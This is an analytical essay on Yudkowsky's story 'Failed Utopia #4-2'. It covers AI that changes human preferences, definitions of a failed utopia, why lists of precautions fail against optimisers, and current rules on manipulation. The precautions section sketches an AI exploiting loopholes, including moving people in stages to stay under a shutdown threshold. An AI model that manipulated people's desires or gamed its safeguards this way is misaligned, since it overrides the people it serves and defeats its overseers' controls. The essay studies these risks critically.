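Other standards avoid the regress because they don't depend on what the changed person thinks. A ban on lying, a cap on how far an AI may shift anyone's preferences, and a switch that an outsider controls all stay in force even if Ruth no longer cares about them. But people still have to choose these standards, and an AI could try to influence that choice. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that the people affected should endorse the values that guide an AI, and that those values should be hard for even a resourceful third party to influence. Both conditions are sensible, but an AI that talks to everybody every day is better placed to influence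 those values than any third party.

None of these replies is complete, but a combination could work reasonably well against a system less capable than the one in the story. People would state in advance which methods they refuse, and could relax a refusal later only after someone independent had checked how they came to want that. The earlier preferences would then restrict the AI's methods without requiring anyone to keep wanting the same things. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a similar reason, which is that people often manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of whose preferences count. That is true of teachers and friends, but unlike the AI in the story, they can't reliably produce the gratitude that would later seem to justify what they did.

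Later preferences still matter for what happens next. Suppose a doctor discovers Edwin's edit after ten years and can reverse it. Edwin's refusal on the night before the edit shows that the AI wronged him, but it doesn't allow the doctor to operate, because Edwin now loves his neighbour and refuses the reversal too. Similarly, no one may send Ian home against his will. An optimiser that cares only about the result can exploit this, since condemning the change afterwards doesn't undo it. By then the two wives may be the only people who still object, so the earlier refusal has to stop the AI before it acts.

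## What should count as a failed utopia

Many commenters on "Failed Utopia #4-2" said they would be glad to live there. One called it an epic improvement on the present and asked whether it had really failed or whether Yudkowsky was just afraid of anything strange. Another noted that people who aren't happily married get a pretty good deal. A third proposed a poll offering a choice between that world and the living standards of 2009 forever, with the same poverty, old age and death.

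Yudkowsky suspected that his readers were being contrary and would have attacked the story if he had called it "Successful Utopia #4-2". But he admitted that he would probably press a button that swapped our world for the story's, because people are dying now and the swap would leave more time to build a better AI. One commenter had suggested the word "mehtopia" for a future much better than our world but much worse than it could be, and Yudkowsky liked it as a name for such a world. The person who coined it thought Mars was worse than a mehtopia, since people who can't kill each other can still make each other miserable.

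Much of this disagreement is about what to compare Mars with. Some readers compared it with the present, and others with a future in which a badly designed AI kills everyone, which Yudkowsky had convinced them was more likely. Yudkowsky himself was comparing it with the best world the AI could have built. One reader objected that the story therefore relies on a third possibility, far better than the other two, that it never describes.

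The button also combines the deportation with benefits that don't require it. On Mars nobody ages, injuries heal, and nobody can commit murder, but the AI could have given people all of this on Earth without separating any families. About 150,000 people died every day in 2009, so it makes sense to accept the deportation if that is the only way to stop the deaths. But someone who presses the button for that reason hasn't approved of the deportation, and can still say that the AI failed.

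The story's timing may also exaggerate how bad Mars is. In *31 Laws of Fun*, his advice on imagining a good future, Yudkowsky warns against judging a utopia by the moment when somebody hears the good news. Streets of gold sound wonderful to a tired peasant, but may not be much fun two months later. One commenter pointed out that the story does the reverse by showing only the hour in which Stephen hears the bad news. Z. M. Davis, whom the story had horrified, later wrote a reply to the younger Davis, calling the new world "a hell of a Kaldor-Hicks improvement". The term means that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in principle, although in practice nobody compensates Stephen's daughter for losing her father.

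### What Yudkowsky thought was missing

Yudkowsky tried to describe the better possibility in the series of posts that includes the story. In *Interpersonal Entanglement*, he responds to a remark that living in a volcano lair with catgirls would be a vast improvement for most of humanity. By "catgirl" he means a romantic partner with no consciousness. He agrees that it would be an improvement and treats the lair as a minimum that any serious proposal for a utopia has to beat, but he objects to the catgirls.

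A friend once told Yudkowsky that he wanted to spend a million years having sex with catgirls. Yudkowsky said he would get bored, and the friend replied that he would modify his brain so that he didn't. Two years later the friend had changed his mind. An optimiser might adopt a plan like his first one, because when a person doesn't fit the life on offer, altering the person may be easier than improving the life.

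Yudkowsky argues that romance is among the most complicated things people enjoy, because each partner has to deal with another mind and shares some of its feelings. If people got the same pleasure from something with no mind, their lives would become simpler, and he fears that losing even one value this large could make human life sterile. He imagines men and women leaving each other for made-to-order partners and dividing the galaxy between the sexes, which he finds "kind of sad".

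The verthandi are conscious, so this argument doesn't quite fit them. Yudkowsky added in the comments that they have different personalities, and that some men turn theirs down and the verthandi move on. A man living with one still has another mind to deal with, but he misses out on what the essay calls "the complexity and interest of loving someone who isn't tailored to your desires". A designer could supply complexity too, though. One commenter compared a well-designed partner to a chess computer, which might give the world's best player more interesting games than any human could.

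The loss of complexity is probably not what we should mourn here, since nobody would design a utopia to include more bitter divorces, even though they are complicated. Stephen's complaint is about Helen and his daughter, Lisa, and it would be just as serious if the verthandi were more complicated company than his family.

Mars does fairly well by the standards of the *31 Laws*. The men have hard work that matters, they must rebuild technology themselves, and no superior being stays around to make them feel unnecessary. That may be why so many readers liked it. But Mars breaks the laws against offering people artificially perfect partners and against making people the "sculpted material" of more powerful gods.

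Yudkowsky's own remedy for the mismatch between men and women is "a few psychological nudges in both sexes", to behaviour or desire, which he bets could remove 90 per cent of the needless frustration. If the nudges to desire acted on the brain, they would be direct changes, which the programmer in the story forbade above all else. The *31 Laws* advise changing environments before minds, and preferring small changes to minds over big ones. The story's AI followed the first half of that advice by leaving every mind alone and making an enormous change to everyone's environment. Yudkowsky evidently thinks this is worse than a small change to their minds.

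Yudkowsky also writes that he would like humanity to stay together but can't quite argue that this wish should bind people who don't share it. Another commenter accused him of cheating, because being trapped would turn almost any world into a dystopia, and asked about an AI that introduced verthandi to an otherwise unchanged Earth. Nobody would have to leave home or give up a spouse. If most people still drifted towards the new partners over a century, Yudkowsky would be sorry, but given that admission, it isn't clear that he could call the result a failure.

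### Five definitions tried on five worlds

A failed utopia lacks something essential that its people value. This definition is ambiguous if the builder has changed the people, because Stephen may value different things after twenty years than he did on his first night. A definition can avoid the ambiguity by specifying which facts about the builder's methods, or about the result, make a utopia a failure.

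Three clear failures and two harmless worlds make a reasonable test for a definition of a failed utopia. The failures are Yudkowsky's Mars, a world in which an AI stimulates the pleasure centres of everybody's brain for ever, and Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932). Huxley's state grows embryos in bottles and stunts the ones it intends for dull work. It gives babies electric shocks to make them dislike books and flowers, plays slogans to sleeping children, and supplies adults with a pleasant drug called soma. Nearly everyone is content. One of the harmless worlds has ordinary schools. In the other, people with depression can ask for a drug that cures it without serious side effects.

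| A utopia fails if | Mars | Universal wireheading | *Brave New World* | Ordinary schools | Requested cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its builder altered minds directly | Passes | Fails | Fails | Pass | Fails |
| Its builder changed preferences by any route | Fails | Fails | Fails, if forming a preference counts as changing it | Fail | Fails |
| Its builder aimed to change preferences | Probably passes | May pass | Fails | Fail | Fails |
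| People would have refused it beforehand | Fails | Fails for most people | No clear answer | Often fail | Passes |
| It lost something valuable, whatever anyone now wants | Fails | Fails | Fails | Pass | Passes |

The first definition is wrong about two cases. It doesn't count Mars as a failed utopia, and it does count the cure, although the patient asked for it. It correctly counts Huxley's world as a failure, but partly by luck. The shocks and slogans are indirect methods, because they work through what babies feel and children hear. If the state gave up soma and stopped interfering with the embryos, it could keep producing contented servants without counting as a failure.

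The second definition covers all the failures, if shaping a baby's preferences counts as changing them, but it also covers nearly everything else. A world would count as a failure if a school taught a child to enjoy reading or a friend got her interested in birds. Limiting the definition to large changes would only partly help, because becoming a parent or recovering from depression also changes people a great deal.

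Defining a failed utopia by whether its builder aimed to change people's desires classifies cases almost backwards. The definition would include a teacher who aims to make children like reading and a psychiatrist who wants her patient to want to get up in the morning. It could exclude an AI that aims only at pleasure. If the AI stimulates people's brains and they stop wanting anything else, that could be a side effect, like the fading of Stephen's love for Helen. The definition works best on Huxley's world, where an official explains that conditioning is meant to make people like the life they can't escape.

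The fourth definition works much better. It distinguishes the story's AI, which admits that people would never have wanted it programmed this way, from the drug, which the depressed patient wanted. But some people would volunteer for wireheading, as Yudkowsky's friend nearly did, and many five-year-olds would refuse school. Huxley's world is the hardest case. The state conditions its citizens before they have any preferences about books, so they never had a chance to refuse. We could consider what their great-grandparents would have wanted, but people's great-grandparents would have refused much of what now seems like progress.

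Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *Eutopia is Scary*. He thinks that if Benjamin Franklin were brought to the twenty-first century, he would probably agree that life had improved, but parts of it would disgust and frighten him, including some of the improvements. Yudkowsky expects a better future to shock us for the same reason. He once tried to invent a good world that would offend him, in which there were no science textbooks and discussing science in public was like giving away the end of a film. He then began to wonder whether abolishing textbooks might actually be a good idea. He adds that an idea isn't right just because it is shocking, since most shocking changes are for the worse.

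So a refusal beforehand is evidence of failure but not proof. A refusal after hearing the reasons for the change is stronger evidence. Franklin owned slaves for much of his life but was president of an abolition society when he died, so he could be persuaded that he had been wrong about something important. One could explain to him why women vote now, using principles he already held about government and consent. The AI can give Stephen only one reason, that he will be happier, and he still objects even though he already understands it.

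### Whose list of valuable things

The last definition classifies all five worlds correctly, and the case for it comes from *Value is Fragile*. In it, Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly all of humanity's values but no capacity for boredom. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants to feel that it has made a discovery or found the perfect lover, but doesn't care whether it has, so it produces only the feelings. Neither mind would complain, because once a value has gone, Yudkowsky writes, "there will be nothing left to want to bring it back". For the same reason, we can't settle whether a wireheaded world has failed by asking its inhabitants.

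The definition gives these answers easily because somebody has already decided what is valuable. A devout reader might say that a happy world without religion had lost the most important thing in it. An atheist would disagree, and the definition can't settle the argument. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have found values that hold for every possible mind. He says that any standard for improving on human morality exists only in human brains. In practice, therefore, "whatever anyone now wants" means "by the values people had before the change". This resembles judging the change by people's earlier preferences, except that their values can lead them to revise those preferences, as valuing liberty could lead Franklin to give up a preference for owning people.

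How badly the story's world fails also depends on which values are on the list. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top, because losing any one would destroy most of the value of the future. All three survive on Mars, so his list supports calling the story's world a mehtopia. It would be a worse failure by a longer list that included family life.

But even a long list can miss something if it includes only kinds of things. In Jiro's version of the story, where the AI re-pairs the whole species, everyone has a happy marriage to a different human being. That world satisfies the item "a loving marriage", even though every husband has lost the woman he married. To cover this loss, the list has to include people's ties to particular people. Since some of those ties end in any world, it also has to specify how many may end, and how, before the world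 has failed.

That last "how" makes the builder's methods relevant again. A world where couples part because they have grown apart may contain as many second marriages as one where an AI reassigned everybody, but most people would call only the AI's world a failure. For cases like this, it is reasonable to combine the fourth and fifth definitions, so that a utopia has failed if it lacks something of great value by the standards people had before, or if it took from them particular people or projects that they would have refused to give up even after hearing the reasons. Ordinary schools and the cure pass this test, while Mars fails both parts. Verthandi on an unchanged Earth would be a borderline case, which seems right.

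### Precaution number 108

Some commenters tried to fix the story's world by improving the programmer's list of precautions. One doubted that anybody would write 107 precautions without mentioning the break-up of marriages. Another asked why the AI should shut down only when 90 per cent of humanity wanted it dead, and suggested 70 per cent, 50 per cent or less. The suggestions reminded a third commenter of a cartoon in which an iceberg pierces all 7,000 hulls of a ship, and a character wonders when humanity will learn to build one with 7,001.

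A ban on breaking up marriages would still let the AI undermine marriage in other ways. It could leave couples legally married and living together but arrange their jobs, neighbours and bedtimes so that they hardly noticed each other. It could give the verthandi only to single people, so that there were no new marriages and the institution died out within a lifetime. It could also wait for husbands and wives to ask for divorces.

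A lower threshold would not help much more. In the story, the AI has already moved everyone by the time the count matters, and its changes outlast it. If the threshold were 50 per cent and the AI had a reason to go on existing, it could move 40 per cent of humanity first, wait for them to become happy, which it expects to take about a week, and then move the next group. One commenter thought the story would be more disturbing if the count had stopped short of 90 per cent and then slowly fallen as people got comfortable.

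Lists of this kind fail because an optimiser searches for whatever the list leaves out. Suppose that 10,000 plans would score higher than any plan people could accept, and that the precautions rule out 9,900 of them. Someone who picked one of the 10,000 at random would have a 1 per cent chance of choosing one that the list missed. An optimiser will carry out the highest-scoring of the remaining 100, so the result is a disaster the programmer didn't foresee, even though he ruled out 99 per cent of them.

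The substitute will often score nearly as well as the plan the programmer banned, and it may be worse for people, as separating the Grasses may be worse than rewiring them. Each further precaution moves the AI to its next-best plan. The list protects people only once the best remaining plan is acceptable to them, and the programmer cannot tell when that is.

He might instead forbid the AI to look for loopholes, which are plans that obey the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose. The AI can avoid loopholes only if it cares about the purpose, and in that case it would hardly need the list.

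A rule about effects prohibits many methods at once. One such rule might be that nobody's love for a husband, wife or child may become weaker than it would have been without the AI. Editing, deportation and clever neighbours would all break this rule in the same way. To enforce it, designers would have to estimate what would have happened without the AI, and find a measure of love that the AI couldn't satisfy by getting people to give the right answers. They would also have to list what to protect, and anything they forgot, such as friendship, would be at risk.

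A rule about effects still requires a list, but a better one, because people know roughly what they care about and very little about how a superintelligence might take it away. A parent can more easily name the three things she would most hate her daughter to lose than every way a stranger might take them. The drawback is that a rule about effects can also block changes people would welcome, as when a woman falls out of love with a man who beats her.

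Applying a rule about aims requires knowing why the AI acts as it does, which its conduct won't reveal. An AI that wants Stephen to forget Helen and an AI that only wants him to be happy could both send him to Mars. Designers would have to include or exclude the aim when they build the AI, as path-specific objectives try to do, and the AI would still change people's desires as a side effect.

The *31 Laws* suggest another solution, which is to stop optimising individual lives. The world would run by stable rules that were the same for everyone, and its builder would do good by choosing those rules well at the start. With nobody searching for ways to make Stephen happier, nobody would find the loopholes. But the story's AI satisfies the letter of this proposal too. It works for a few hours, sets the same conditions for every man on Mars, and disappears. All its optimising went into the starting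 conditions, which included the person weeping in the corner of Stephen's cell.

### What current rules forbid

Legislators and AI companies are already writing rules about influence for systems far weaker than the one in the story. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the objective or effect of the techniques is to materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to somebody.

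This ban combines nearly every approach. "Subliminal" describes an indirect route, since a hidden image still enters through the eyes. "Purposefully" and "objective" are about aims, while "effect" and "harm" are about results. The condition about informed decisions protects people's reasoning, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the underlying goal is to keep people able to decide autonomously. Because a practice has to meet several conditions at once, the ban is much narrower than a general prohibition of manipulative AI. According to the Act's preamble, the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, for example with the patient's explicit consent, so the requested cure is still allowed.

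The harm condition is hard to apply when a system changes what people want. Edwin is content, and he would tell a court that the AI did him a favour. His wife has a stronger complaint, because the Act counts significant harm to another person. The same is true of Ian, if hiding the AI's choice of neighbour amounts to deception. Stephen's AI uses no hidden stimulus and is open with him about the separation and the reason for it, so Article 5(1)(a) probably wouldn't cover it, although other laws forbid kidnapping. If an AI left a whole population content, with nobody outside it to object, a court might struggle to find any harm.

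Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026) describes prohibitions that the EU is also adding to its list, which take effect on 2 December 2026 and cover certain realistic images that AI systems generate or manipulate. This is a sensible way to legislate for today's products, because companies, unlike a superintelligence, need time to find a substitute for a banned practice, and legislators can ban the substitute too.

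Anthropic has mostly taken a different approach with its model Claude. In announcing the model's constitution, Anthropic explained that specific rules are more predictable and easier to test, but can be "applied poorly in unanticipated situations". It therefore keeps a few absolute prohibitions for the highest-stakes cases and otherwise relies on broad principles and the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation mainly by how it treats a person's reasoning. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and it should appeal to people's emotions only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. As a check, it suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

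The check works well on Ian's AI, because its plan depended on Ian not knowing that someone had chosen his neighbour, but it works badly on Stephen's AI, which tells him within minutes of his waking up that it has ended his marriage, and why. A principle can also cover cases its authors never imagined, which a list can't, but only if the system applying it cares about what the principle is for. Training is supposed to produce that care, but we can't tell whether it has from how the principle is worded.

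OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, relies more on the assistant's aims. The 2025 versions prohibit the assistant from steering users, directly or indirectly, in pursuit of its own agenda, and list psychological manipulation and concealing relevant facts as examples. The word "indirectly" rules out the excuse that the story's AI relies on. But the rule is about the assistant's own agenda, and an assistant that steered a man away from his wife purely to make him happier might claim that it was pursuing his agenda instead.

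A section OpenAI added in October 2025 comes closer to covering what happens in the story. It says the assistant should support people's connections to the wider world, even when they treat it as a companion, and should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself. This protects the relationships through which a person's desires would be changed indirectly, whether or not the user minds losing them. But the section governs what a chatbot says to its user, so it would not stop a more capable system from finding an attractive tenant for the house next door.
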